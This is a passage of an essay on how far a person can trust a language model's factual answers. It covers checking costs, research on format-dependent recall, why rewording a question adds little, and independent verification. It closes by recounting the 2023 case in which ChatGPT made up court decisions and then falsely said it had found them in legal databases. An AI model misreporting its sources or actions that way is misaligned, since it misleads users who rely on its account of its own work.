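Most of this advice requires information that Nora doesn't have. She can't rely on the answer to degree 0.9 unless someone has tested the question in ten wordings, and in that case she would do better to ask that person what the capital is. The contextual advice is easier to follow because she knows the price of her train ticket. If the ticket costs €120 and there is a one in ten chance that she is going to the wrong city, she stands to lose €12 on average, so it is well worth taking a minute to check an atlas. Even a very rough guess at the risk would lead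 to the same decision.

Some evidence supports the advice to ask in the right way. In experiments by Elhelo and colleagues, facts that a model first learned to give in its own words appeared on time in most other formats in 40% to 90% of cases. For facts that it first learned to pick out or judge, the figure was only 3% to 42%. A correct answer to an open question is therefore better evidence of broad access to the fact than a correct choice from a list. Letting the model reason in writing may also help. When the researchers switched off the components for one format in Gemma 2 9B, its accuracy on the locations of landmarks fell by 20% to 72% if it had to answer at once, but by only 12% to 30% if it could write out its reasoning first.

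If Nora asked again in different words, she would probably see "Berlin" again and not discover the flaw. She has already typed one of the nine good wordings, so her chance of hitting the bad one next is only 1 in 9. A repeated answer also does little to rule out stable errors. Suppose that a model is right in every wording for 80% of questions like hers, right in nine wordings out of ten for another 10%, and wrong in the same way every time for the last 10%. A single answer then has an 89% chance of being correct. If a second wording produces the same answer, the chance rises only to 89.8%. She would learn far more from disagreement, which would show that the question was one of the unstable ones.

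Checking a model's answer against a source with different faults is much more useful than asking the model again in different words. Pritchard allows that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they look out for errors and have independent support for what they believe, because their basis is then safe even though the AI alone is not. The support must be independent of the AI, though. Magnus recalls that a judge fined two American lawyers in 2023 after they submitted court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and got the reply that it had found them in legal databases, which it had no access to.
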